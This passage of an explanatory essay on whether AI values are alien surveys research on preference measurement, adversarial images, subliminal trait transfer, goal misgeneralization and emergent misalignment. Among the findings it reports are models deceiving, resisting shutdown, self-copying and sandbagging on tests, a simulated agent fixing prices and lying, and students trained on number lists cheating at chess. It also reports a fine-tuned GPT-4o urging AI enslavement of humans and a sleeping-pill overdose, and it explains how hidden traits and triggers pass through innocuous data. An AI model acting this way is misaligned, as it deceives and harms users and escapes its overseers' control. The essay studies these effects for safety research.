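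Carlsmith replies that a language model has the concept of honesty early, whereas humans had no concept of fitness for evolution to work with. This difference matters because training adjusts existing machinery. Marks and colleagues compare this to how evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones for different uses in vertebrates instead of producing new ones. If a small adjustment can connect an existing representation of honesty to the model's choices, training is more likely to make that adjustment than to build an unfamiliar drive from scratch.

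Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, raised a different objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Evolution shaped minds only indirectly, by adjusting genes that set up a brain, which then learned over a lifetime. Training changes the network itself, example by example, so it is more like that learning than like evolution. This weakens the analogy considerably, but the worry remains, because a brain's reward signals don't produce people who want only those signals, or who want exactly what their parents and teachers tried to teach them.

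The usual rejoinder to Carlsmith is that "the genie knows but doesn't care", meaning that a model can understand human values without sharing them. The text that teaches a model what honesty is also teaches it what people like to hear. Whenever a rater mistakes a pleasing falsehood for the truth, a model that aims to please the rater scores better than one that aims to be honest. Early knowledge of human concepts is therefore a reason to expect a model to value things people can name, but a much weaker reason to expect it to value the right things. Wanting approval is very human, but a mind that wanted only high scores would be as lopsided as the one obsessed with tidy desks.

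### What lies behind the character

A language model can write as a saint or as a murderer, so it is not obvious whose motives, if anyone's, it has. Yudkowsky and Soares liken it to an actress, and in the same supplement they explain why a network would not predict people by becoming like them. A person can guess what Alice will do when she is angry by getting a little angry himself and seeing what he would do, because human brains have the same basic structure. A network starts out nothing like the people it must predict, so it cannot use itself as a template. Reasoning well about an uncertain event also requires considering many possibilities, and it usually doesn't involve running through the event as if it were happening. They conclude that a chatbot's noble sentiments are a performance, and that whatever produces them is not very human-like.

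On the persona selection model, too, the network is distinct from the characters it simulates, but the goals and preferences an assistant shows belong mostly to one character, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues cite, among other evidence, some surprising effects of training. When researchers train a model to insert security flaws into code without being asked, it starts to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. This doesn't happen if the users in the training examples ask for insecure code. The difference makes sense if training changes what kind of character the Assistant is, because a person who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious, while one who writes insecure code on request is just doing what was asked.

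Marks and colleagues also report that a feature inside GPT-4o that controls this kind of misbehaviour activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in the training text. They infer that dangerous AI behaviour will probably come from traits people recognize, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, rather than from alien drives.

The paperclip maximizer, the standard example of an AI with an alien value, has turned up in the output of a real system. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what set it apart from other assistants, and started its answer for it with a private thought about not revealing "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's training rewarded this goal. More likely, the model was reproducing a stock character, the scheming AI that people have so often written about.

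The actress analogy is incomplete here. An actress has a life outside the theatre and wants things her characters don't, but a network trained only to predict text may want nothing at all. Marks and colleagues call this the operating system view, on which the network runs its characters as a computer runs programs, with no aims of its own. At the other extreme, the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional tentacled monster, holds that the network has alien goals and plays the Assistant to serve them. That a predictor need not resemble people doesn't favour the shoggoth view over the operating system view. If a network does have values of its own, they must have come from something in its training.

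Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate, since programs have learned Go through it alone, with no human characters to imitate. Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility, a simple mechanism that selects which character to play. If developers trained a model to keep users engaged, it might learn to switch characters until it found one that the user liked. The model would then have a drive towards engagement that none of its characters shared. Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to be crude and its goal to be easy to guess from the training.

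One of their experiments shows that a trained model's preferences extend beyond the Assistant's own speech. They wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide whether the model will solve a problem about dice or help poison a city's water supply, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's words. The model wrote the result that led to the dice problem 88 per cent of the time and the other result 1 per cent of the time. Across fifty variants of the test, the version with only pre-training was typically close to even between the two results. The trained network had somehow acquired the Assistant's preference and applied it even when writing someone else's lines. Both extreme views can accommodate this finding, and it is not evidence of alien values, since humans also prefer to avoid mass poisoning.

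Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. They think this explanation could become less accurate as developers do more reinforcement learning, though they had not noticed this during 2025. They also warn that features carried over from pre-training may be the easiest to interpret, which would bias the evidence towards those features.

### Measuring what models prefer

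Whether a model's values are alien is a question only if it has values, and researchers have tried to find out by making models choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew up 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed them in pairs to 23 language models, which had to answer "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options in the other order, then fitted a model in which each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*):

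*P*(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference in utility into a probability. For instance, if *x* is one unit better than *y* and each has a variance of one half, the formula predicts that the language model will choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. Preference cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have coherent value systems that nobody designed.

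"Utility Engineering" estimated how much a model values different numbers of lives by fitting a logarithmic curve for each country and comparing the curves. GPT-4o appeared willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also seemed to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Ranking lives by nationality is repugnant, but many people have done it, and valuing oneself above a stranger is normal.

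Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubted that the ranking of lives was real. They asked GPT-4o to compare the same eleven countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and it chose that option for every pair. When they removed the middle option, the model again favoured some countries over others. They also tested five models on survey questions for which they had data from fifteen countries. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, should not have mattered, but it often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between one country's people and another's.

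This does not show that GPT-4o values all lives equally. Any assistant trained to be polite would learn to answer "no preference", and Mazeika and colleagues had noted that the model may deny having such preferences when asked outright. A person who ranked lives by nationality might also give that answer. The forced choice has the opposite problem, because someone with no preference must still choose, and a slight leaning towards one word could then look like a conviction. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of fitting utility curves, so they did not repeat the original measurement exactly. But they did show that the ten-to-one figure depends heavily on how researchers ask the question.

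*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) found the same sensitivity in a different comparison. The researchers had 24 models rank sixteen values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and checked whether the rankings matched the models' choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. When models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" about the values themselves, they did so in 48 to 100 per cent of cases. Discarding those answers while still forcing a choice in the dilemmas improved the match, for one large model from a correlation of about 0.2 to about 0.7. Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models. The models' firm preferences therefore seem to predict their behaviour, but they have fewer firm preferences than forced choices suggest.

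Some models are also much steadier than others. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between sooner and later rewards, using eight framings. Some shifted by more than 20 percentage points between framings, while others barely moved. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers one explanation for inconsistent choices, which is that a single model has several preference orderings. That would fit a system that can play many characters. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) also reports large inconsistencies, but notes that people are inconsistent too, for example in what they say they would pay for something. The right comparison is with human answers to the same questions.

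### When the model has to do the work

Most of these experiments record only hypothetical choices. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a batch of a task and a batch twice as long. Some tasks were tedious, such as alphabetizing words, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Models chose the shorter batch more often when the task was tedious, even when the amount of text they would have to write was the same. The difference was greater in more capable models.

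In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Nearly all of them most preferred questions that the researchers had designed to elicit what models write when free to write anything. These questions mostly asked for reflection on abstract topics, and Wang and colleagues call the preference "leisure" seeking. All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and they avoided obscene questions even more strongly. When the models chose between samples of professional work, they tended to favour scientific and technical jobs and to rank real estate last.

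Wang and colleagues argue that training does not obviously explain several of these preferences. Developers reward models for doing tedious work, and it is hard to see why they would teach a model to dislike real estate. But the researchers had no access to versions of the models from before post-training, so they could not check where the preferences came from. The labels might also be misleading, since real estate tasks may share some other feature that models dislike. More capable models had fewer preference cycles when choosing questions, but the evidence for the same trend with professional tasks largely disappeared once the researchers excluded models that strongly tended to choose an option by its position.

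Most of the preferences are ones an office worker would recognize, such as a dislike of drudgery, a taste for musing and a reluctance to give people bad news. Even the oddest, the aversion to real estate, would not be remarkable in a person. Wang and colleagues did not give people the same choices, so they could not measure how far the models' preferences differ from human ones.

Forced choices are also poorly suited to finding alien values, because people or language models write the options, which describe things people have already thought of. A model that valued some statistical property of its own output could not show this by choosing among parrots, policies and human lives. Giving models free time is a better test, and Wang and colleagues tried it. When the models could write about anything, an AI rater labelled 84 per cent of their 400 essays "contemplative", and memory was the most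 common theme. When they had a computer to use, two of the strongest models drew mathematical patterns and another read astronomy news. None of this looks alien, though people had designed the setting and made the tools.

### Misbehaviour for reasons people can follow

The most direct evidence would be an AI that did something seriously wrong to get something no human wants. In November 2025, Carlsmith wrote that there had not yet been an especially worrying case of this, though that could change fast. Models had deceived people, resisted shutdown, tried to copy themselves out of their developers' control and deliberately done badly on tests, but in pursuit of goals that people could understand. Some were trying to be helpful or avoid causing harm, some were trying to finish a task, and some had slipped into a recognizable character. Others may have come to value power or survival for its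 own sake.

Later incidents have not obviously broken the pattern. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied to lower its costs, both familiar ways of pursuing a goal it had been given. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was far more serious, but nothing in Pachocki's account points to a strange desire.

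Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI often count evidence from AI behaviour in only one direction. They treat the behaviour of Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened users in 2023, as a sign that making AI safe is hard, but they don't treat the rarity of such episodes as a sign that it is easy. He is right that the good cases should count too. The record is some evidence that current models don't have alien values, or at least none strong enough to lead to serious misconduct in the situations those models have faced.

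Resistance to shutdown is weaker evidence about a model's terminal values than it looks, because nearly any goal gives an agent a reason to survive, gain resources and do what its overseers reward. A paperclip maximizer that could not yet make paperclips would resist shutdown and complete its tasks, and so would a model that had simply picked up a human wish to live. We could tell them apart in a situation where survival conflicts with the goal it would otherwise serve, but few of the recorded incidents include such a conflict.

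A model can also have a familiar goal but an alien motive. People who want to finish a task normally want it for some reason, and they stop when finishing it no longer serves that reason. Suppose a model cheats to make a test pass when the user only wanted working software. We can ask, as Anscombe would, what the model wants the passing test for. It may be trying, mistakenly, to please the user. But if it wants the test to pass for its own sake, its desire is like wanting a saucer of mud for no further reason, which is Anscombe's example.

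## Alien sensitivities: reacting to features of the input that people ignore

Some odd behaviour depends on how the user types a request. In the earlier example of a company's customer assistant, two consecutive spaces in a question make an otherwise honest system lie, though the lie serves no strange goal. By contrast, a model that had the goal of making a test pass for its own sake would have that goal however the user typed the request.

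One can test for an alien sensitivity by giving the system two inputs that people treat as the same case. If the system acts differently on them, and chance does not explain the difference, it has an alien sensitivity to whatever distinguishes the two inputs. The test relies on people's considered judgement because people also react to things they would call irrelevant. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites studies in which people's moral judgements shifted with the order of the scenarios or the wording of the question. Someone who saw both versions side by side would normally say that the order should not matter.

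The same test works for training, with sets of training examples in place of single inputs. If nobody can see a relevant difference between two sets, but a model trained on one behaves differently from a model trained on the other, the training process has an alien sensitivity. This is true even if the finished model never reacts to an odd space or a stray pixel. Testers can look for sensitivities in a finished model by varying its inputs, but sensitivities in training are harder to catch because developers would have to know which apparently harmless examples to suspect.

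### Adding up ten thousand small changes

The best-studied alien sensitivities are those of image classifiers. An adversarial image is one that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy started with a photograph that GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. They changed each pixel by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The network then labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence, although the two versions look identical to a person.

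Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a program decides whether a photograph shows a gorilla by multiplying the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adding up the results:

*s* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>10,000</sub>*x*<sub>10,000</sub>

Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. A positive total means "gorilla" and a negative one means "not a gorilla". One photograph scores +0.6.

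1. Someone darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01, and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01.
2. Each of these changes lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.
3. There are 10,000 changes and they all push the same way, so together they lower the score by 1.
4. The score falls from +0.6 to −0.4, and the program answers "not a gorilla".

No pixel has changed by more than a hundredth of the brightness range. The changes have a large effect only because they line up with the weights. If each pixel got brighter or darker by 0.01 at random, the effects would mostly cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.01. The effect also depends on the number of pixels. In a picture of 100 pixels with the same weights, even perfectly aligned changes would move the score by only 0.01.

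A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but a computer can calculate how slightly brightening each pixel in a given picture would change the network's score. Goodfellow and colleagues used this calculation to decide whether to brighten or darken each pixel. On handwritten digits, they allowed much larger changes that still left the digits legible. A simple linear classifier for telling 3s from 7s got 1.6 per cent of the original images wrong and 99 per cent of the altered ones. A deeper network that read all ten digits got 89.4 per cent of the altered images wrong. They concluded that networks are vulnerable to these changes because they behave too much like the weighted sum above.

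### Errors, hidden knowledge or artefacts

This linearity account can be tested. Many networks divide the space of possible pictures into regions, and within each region the output is an exact weighted sum of the pixels. If linearity explains adversarial images, a photograph and its altered copy should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different ones, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. This refutes the strict form of the account, but a looser version could still hold, since the effects of many small pixel changes can still add up if the weights change only a little from one region to the next.

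In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that classifiers react to patterns that people cannot see but that do help to tell one kind of object from another. To test this, they took a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, altered each one so that a network would put it in a randomly chosen category, and labelled it with that category. To a person the labels look like nonsense, with dogs labelled "cat" and ships labelled "frog".

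They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs. It labelled 63.3 per cent of them correctly, where guessing would have given 10 per cent. Nothing a person could see in the training pictures matched their labels, so the network must have learned from the alterations. The patterns it learned must also occur in unaltered photographs of cats and frogs.

Some adversarial images instead exploit plain errors in a network. In a published comment on the experiment, Preetum Nakkiran described how to make such images. They fool one network but not others, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful about real photographs.

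The philosopher Cameron Buckner pointed out in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020) that a pattern can predict labels without being a feature of the objects. For example, a lens flare in a photograph comes from the way light passes through the camera, not from the scene, but someone who understands lenses can use it to work out where the sun was. The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found might likewise come from how networks process pictures. Buckner argued that researchers need a theory of such artefacts before they can tell whether this is the case.

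The answer affects how to handle a sensitivity. If the hidden patterns are real features of cats, a network that reacts to them is using information that people miss, and making it ignore them would throw that information away. If they are artefacts, the network may be relying on patterns that stop being useful when the pictures come from a different source. The 63.3 per cent figure cannot show which is true, because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training ones.

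### The same images sway people

These patterns can also affect people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Gamaleldin Elsayed, Shreya Shankar and colleagues altered photographs to fool several networks at once. They showed people each photograph for about a fifteenth of a second and made them choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". People made more mistakes when the alteration pointed to the wrong label than when the researchers added the same alteration upside down. The upside-down alteration obscures the photograph just as much, so poor visibility alone does not explain the mistakes. When the photograph showed neither animal, people tended to choose the label that the alteration favoured.

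Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They might show people two copies of a photograph of a vase, one altered to make networks call it a cat and the other to make them call it a truck, and ask which looked more like a cat. People chose the "cat" copy more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

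These experiments make the sensitivity look less foreign, though it still differs from human perception. People seem to register some of the same patterns but give them very little weight. In the second study, people leaned slightly towards one vase when they had to choose, but nobody would expect them to call it a cat if asked what it was. A network can change its answer completely and with great confidence.

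The problem persists. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks on altered images and reached about 74 per cent accuracy on altered versions of the same ten-category photographs, whereas the best classifiers label almost all the unaltered ones correctly. They estimate that accuracy on altered pictures will level off near 90 per cent however large the networks become. People's accuracy also levelled off near 90 per cent, because some alterations within the usual limits change what a small picture looks like. Part of the gap between the networks' accuracy on altered and unaltered pictures is therefore not evidence of alien perception.

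In 2025, Javier Rando and colleagues wrote that progress had been slow even on simple problems of this kind, and argued that the corresponding problems for language models are harder to define, solve and measure. Carlsmith still thinks image classifiers can be reliable enough to use.

### Traits that travel through numbers

The most striking sensitivity in training appeared in language models, as Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Their main experiment had four stages.

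1. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls.
2. The teacher continued lists of random-looking numbers, and software discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student never saw the instruction about owls.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal in fifty different wordings.

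The original model, GPT-4.1 nano, named the owl 12 per cent of the time, while the student named it more than 60 per cent of the time. Students that learned from a teacher without the instruction showed no such rise. A person comparing the two sets of numbers would have no reason to expect them to produce different results. When earlier training had made the teacher malicious, the student became malicious too, giving harmful answers to nearly 10 per cent of neutral questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

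The trait passed only when teacher and student started from the same model, or from very closely related ones. A language model's adjustable numbers each affect many things at once, so a change that makes it love owls also slightly changes how it continues a list. When the student learns to continue lists as the teacher does, its numbers shift partly in the direction that separated the teacher from the original. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) puts this geometrically. Let Δ be the direction from the original model to the teacher, and δ the change that training makes to the student. If

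δ · Δ > 0

and δ is small enough, the student ends up closer to the teacher. In an unrelated model the same lists call for different changes, which have no particular connection with owls.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this condition in *Beyond Owls*, using a skill instead of a preference. They trained a teacher model to count letters, then had it answer ordinary requests unrelated to counting. When a student from the same original model was trained on those answers, its counting accuracy rose from 27.3 to as much as 59.8 per cent. The accuracy of a student from a different model family went from 9.8 to 9.5 per cent.

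Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) give a more specific explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction. They found that the instruction to love an animal acts much like such a vector, and that the student learns a similar one. When they undid the student's shift along its vector, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared. The account also predicts that some preferences will not pass to students. Vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not change the original model's stated favourite, and students did not acquire a taste for these animals. The account seems to fit simple tastes better than skills, since Dubiński and colleagues found that the best single vector for letter counting did worse than their best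 student.

Researchers disagree about how easily this happens in practice. Many developers train a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, instead of changing all of a model's numbers. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect vanished when they trained the whole model and was weak when the adapter was very small or very large. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) traced part of this pattern to using the same training speed for adapters of every size. When they tuned the speed for each size, the smallest adapters transmitted the trait best.

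Feng and colleagues trained a student model on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats. The student named the cat 87 per cent of the time after training with the smallest adapter, but only 3 per cent of the time after full training. With 500,000 lists, full training also transmitted the preference strongly. The effect can therefore occur without adapters, but it depends heavily on choices that developers make for other reasons. Restricting how much a model can change is a standard way to keep its behaviour close to the original, but here it had the opposite result.

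Nief and colleagues also found that a preference acquired in training could depend on an irrelevant detail of the input. They trained a student model on lists of numbers written by a teacher model that loved wolves, and a line before each list told the student it was ChatGPT. When later questions about animals began with the same line, the student named the wolf in 97.9 per cent of its answers. When the line said it was Qwen, its real identity, the figure fell to 0.9 per cent. A person who read the lists would not have guessed that ChatGPT likes wolves, because nothing in them said so. The name may not be wholly irrelevant to a model that plays characters, however, since the model might take the two names to refer to different characters with different tastes.

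*Beyond Owls* reports a sensitivity that passed from one model to another. A teacher model had learned to answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Its students, trained only on number lists, answered in French on 23.5 per cent of questions with women's names and never on questions with men's names or no name. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Its students, also trained only on numbers, tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. Students of teachers that did not cheat tried to cheat less often than the original model.

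In both experiments, the students learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible next numbers, which contain more information than the numbers alone. When students learned from only the numbers, the French habit transferred more weakly and took about fifty times as many lists. Dubiński and colleagues present these results as proof that such transfer is possible, but do not claim that it happens in commercial training.

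### When a sensitivity belongs to motivation

When a classifier mistakes a gorilla for a school bus, we learn nothing about what it wants, if it wants anything. The customer assistant is a harder case, because two spaces change whether it tells the truth. The spaces might make it misread the question, for instance as a request for a line of fiction, while leaving its commitment to honesty unchanged. But if it reads the question correctly and knowingly gives a false answer, the spaces have affected its motivation.

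Researchers could try to tell these apart by having the assistant restate the question before it answers, or by looking inside it for signs that it represents the answer as false. If it understands what it is doing, they would still need to know whether the exception is part of its values. Parfit's man who does not care about future Tuesdays plans around his indifference, so the indifference is part of his values. But a person who tells secrets when drunk may still value discretion and regret the lapse.

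Researchers could test this by telling the assistant, in a message with normal spacing, how double spaces affect it, and offering it a tool that removes them from incoming questions. The assistant would have a reason to use the tool if it values honesty, but not if its values include an exception for questions with double spaces.

By this standard, few of the known cases clearly involve motivation. The student that loved wolves understood questions about animals whatever its opening line was, so the line seems to have changed its preference rather than its perception. But a model gives up nothing by naming a favourite animal, and the answer may be only a way of talking. The chess students are better evidence because they acted on what they had learned. Their alien sensitivity, however, was to the training data, and the motive it produced was a familiar one, a readiness to cheat in order to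 win.

### Moral choices and the form of the question

If trivial details can switch a model's motives on and off, they should affect its moral choices. Khan and colleagues found that changing the order of the answer options often changed models' stated values. More recent studies have looked at models' verdicts on particular cases.

In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) put 14 ethical dilemmas to 23 models and collected 39,975 decisions. They worded each dilemma in four ways. One version said that someone should take an action, another said that they should not, and the other two put the action in a conditional sentence. Elkins and Chun recorded each answer as support for the action or opposition to it, so disagreeing with "should not" counted as support. A model's score on a dilemma was its highest rate of support across the four versions minus its lowest. A score of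 0 means the wording made no difference to the rate of support, and the maximum is 1. The average was 0.52, and small open models scored about 2.2 times as high as commercial ones.

These scores probably overstate how much irrelevant wording sways models. Someone who thinks an action is permissible but optional will disagree both that a person should do it and that they should not. That view is consistent, but the conversion counts the first answer as opposition and the second as support, which gives the maximum score. A model that agrees with both statements because it has overlooked the word "not" gets the same score. Elkins and Chun suspect that trouble with negation causes much of the instability. Overlooking negation is a serious fault, but it is the opposite of an alien sensitivity, because the model ignores something that people consider crucial.

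The differences between models are still informative. Gemini 3 Flash scored zero in at least six of the seven areas of life that the dilemmas covered, while the small open model OLMo 3 7B scored the maximum in all seven. Step-by-step reasoning lowered scores in some cases but not in others.

Reversing the order of two options is a cleaner test, because on any reasonable view the right choice doesn't depend on which option comes first. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that this changed one model's verdict in 14.3 per cent of highly ambiguous moral dilemmas. After further training, in which the model rewarded its own moral arguments, the figure fell to 6.6 per cent. But the training did not make the model's judgement more independent. The model accepted a user's slanted description of a situation slightly more often than before, in 7.5 per cent of cases instead of 5.2. When it heard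 the same conflict from each side, it also sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as it had before the training.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in four models. Their verdicts were fairly stable when the researchers added superficial noise to a story, but often changed when the researchers told the story from a different point of view or asked for the verdict in a different way. The dependence on point of view is hardly alien, because people who hear one side of a quarrel also tend to sympathize with the teller. Before calling any of these effects alien, researchers would need to ask people the same pairs of questions and find a clear difference. *Do large language models rank moral values?* describes it as unsettled whether such effects are larger in models than in humans.

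## Unpredictable extrapolation: behaviour in new situations that people cannot forecast

Extrapolation counts as unpredictable here if people who know about a system's training and past behaviour can do little better than guess. Because this depends on what people know, unpredictability can disappear without any change in the system. Once an engineer discovers how the double spaces affect the customer assistant, its lies are easy to forecast, although it is as sensitive to spaces as before.

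Forecasts can also succeed at one level of detail and fail at another. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so nobody can predict whether a model's next answer will be a lie, but a forecast that a fifth of its answers will be lies may still be exactly right.

Unpredictable behaviour need not be bad. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on instructions that were almost all in English, but the model also followed some instructions in other languages. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) mentions that the same model gave competent answers to questions its developers had not meant it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. Bad behaviour can also be easy to foresee, as developers who train a model to comply with every request should expect it to help with burglaries.

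### How many rules fit the training examples

Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe every situation a system can meet, such as whether the user is a child and whether the request involves money. There are then 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible situations, and a rule tells the system whether to help or refuse in each. Training on 200 situations settles the answer for those 200 but not for the other 824. The system could help or refuse in each of those, so 2<sup>824</sup> rules, a number with 249 digits, fit the training examples perfectly. After training on 1,000 situations, more than 16 million rules would still fit.

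Exactly half of the 2<sup>824</sup> rules that fit the training examples give the answer "help" in any one of the 824 situations outside those examples. A learner that picked one of these rules at random would do no better in those situations than a coin toss. More than 99 per cent of the rules each match the intended rule in only 370 to 454 of the 824.

Real networks do much better than this on new inputs, even though they can learn bad rules. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that standard image networks can perfectly learn random labels for a large set of photographs. With sensible labels, the same networks learn rules that also work on new photographs.

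Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis offered part of an explanation in 2018. They took a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs, for which there are 2<sup>128</sup> possible rules, and repeatedly set its adjustable numbers at random. Simple rules came up again and again, even though the same rule would almost never have appeared twice if all rules were equally likely. This suggests that training, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them until the network fits the examples, will tend to arrive at a simple rule.

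A preference for simple rules can remove nearly all the ambiguity in the example. Only 20 rules depend on exactly one feature, such as "refuse if the request involves money" or its opposite. If the intended rule is one of these and the 200 training situations are varied, each of the other 19 will soon give a wrong answer on one of them.

### Does a bias towards simplicity answer the argument?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope think it does. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), they pointed out that counting the rules that fit would also prove that neural networks never generalize, which is false. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in their book that a powerful AI's preferences might be so chaotic that training it twice would give different results. But in 2018, Felix Draxler and colleagues found that they could gradually turn one trained image network into another, trained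 separately, while keeping its error on the training examples low. Separate runs therefore don't seem to end in isolated solutions. However, all 2<sup>824</sup> rules have a low error on the training examples, so the finding doesn't show that the two networks would act alike on other examples.

The bias towards simple rules also helps only if the intended rule is the simplest one that fits, by the network's standard of simplicity. Goodman used "grue" to show that what counts as simple depends on the concepts one starts with. The hidden patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs were evidently easy for a network to learn, though people can't see them. The intended rule may also be more complicated than another rule that fits, as direct translation may be for the reporter in the diamond vault.

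Two rules can also be equally simple. If, in the 200 training situations, every child happened to ask about money and no adult did, "refuse if the user is a child" and "refuse if the request involves money" would both fit.

Belrose and Pope are right that a network's behaviour can be predictable even when many rules fit its training data. But forecasting it still requires knowing which rules are simple for the network, and nobody can yet work that out from its design.

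### The coin and the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to play CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so going to the coin and going to the far right had the same result. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

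Ngo and colleagues describe another of their experiments, in which the program earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. In training, there were more boxes than keys. When there were more keys than boxes, the program kept collecting keys long after it had enough.

Ngo and colleagues distinguish this failure, called goal misgeneralization, from a loss of skill. A program that fell into every pit on an unfamiliar level would have failed to carry over its abilities. The CoinRun program kept its abilities but used them for the wrong goal. A better understanding of the game would help the first program but could make the second pursue the wrong goal more efficiently.

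These failures were not very mysterious. The researchers had built the games so that two goals would fit the training, and anyone who knew where the coin had been could have named both goals, but could not have said which one the program would learn. The behaviour isn't alien either, since someone playing a platform game without instructions would probably run to the right, and people also hoard things they once had too few of.

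### When the same training gives different results

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting values of a small final layer, both set at random. On new sentence pairs like those in training, they all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

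The researchers then tested the copies on less common pairs of sentences. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", though both contain the same words. On such pairs, the worst copy scored 0 per cent and the best 66.2 per cent. The copies that failed seemed to treat a sentence as following from any other that contains all its words, a mistake a careless reader might also make.

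Someone who knew everything about BERT and its training examples, but not the random numbers used in training, could not have predicted how a particular copy would perform. Testing that copy would have shown how it performed, but only if someone had thought to swap the doctor and the lawyer.

BERT is tiny by present standards, but repeated runs still differ. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) report in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that some side effects of training disappear when they train on the same data again. But of the datasets they selected for their effects on one small model, 72 per cent had the same effects on all five other models they tried. The share was only 53 per cent for the datasets whose effects were hardest to guess.

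### From insecure code to praise for Hitler

The best-known surprise of this kind is emergent misalignment, the effect mentioned earlier in which a model trained to slip security flaws into code becomes malicious in general. Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues discovered it in February 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant writes insecure code without mentioning the flaw, then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were malicious or otherwise misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The retrained model said that AI should enslave humans, and suggested that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills.

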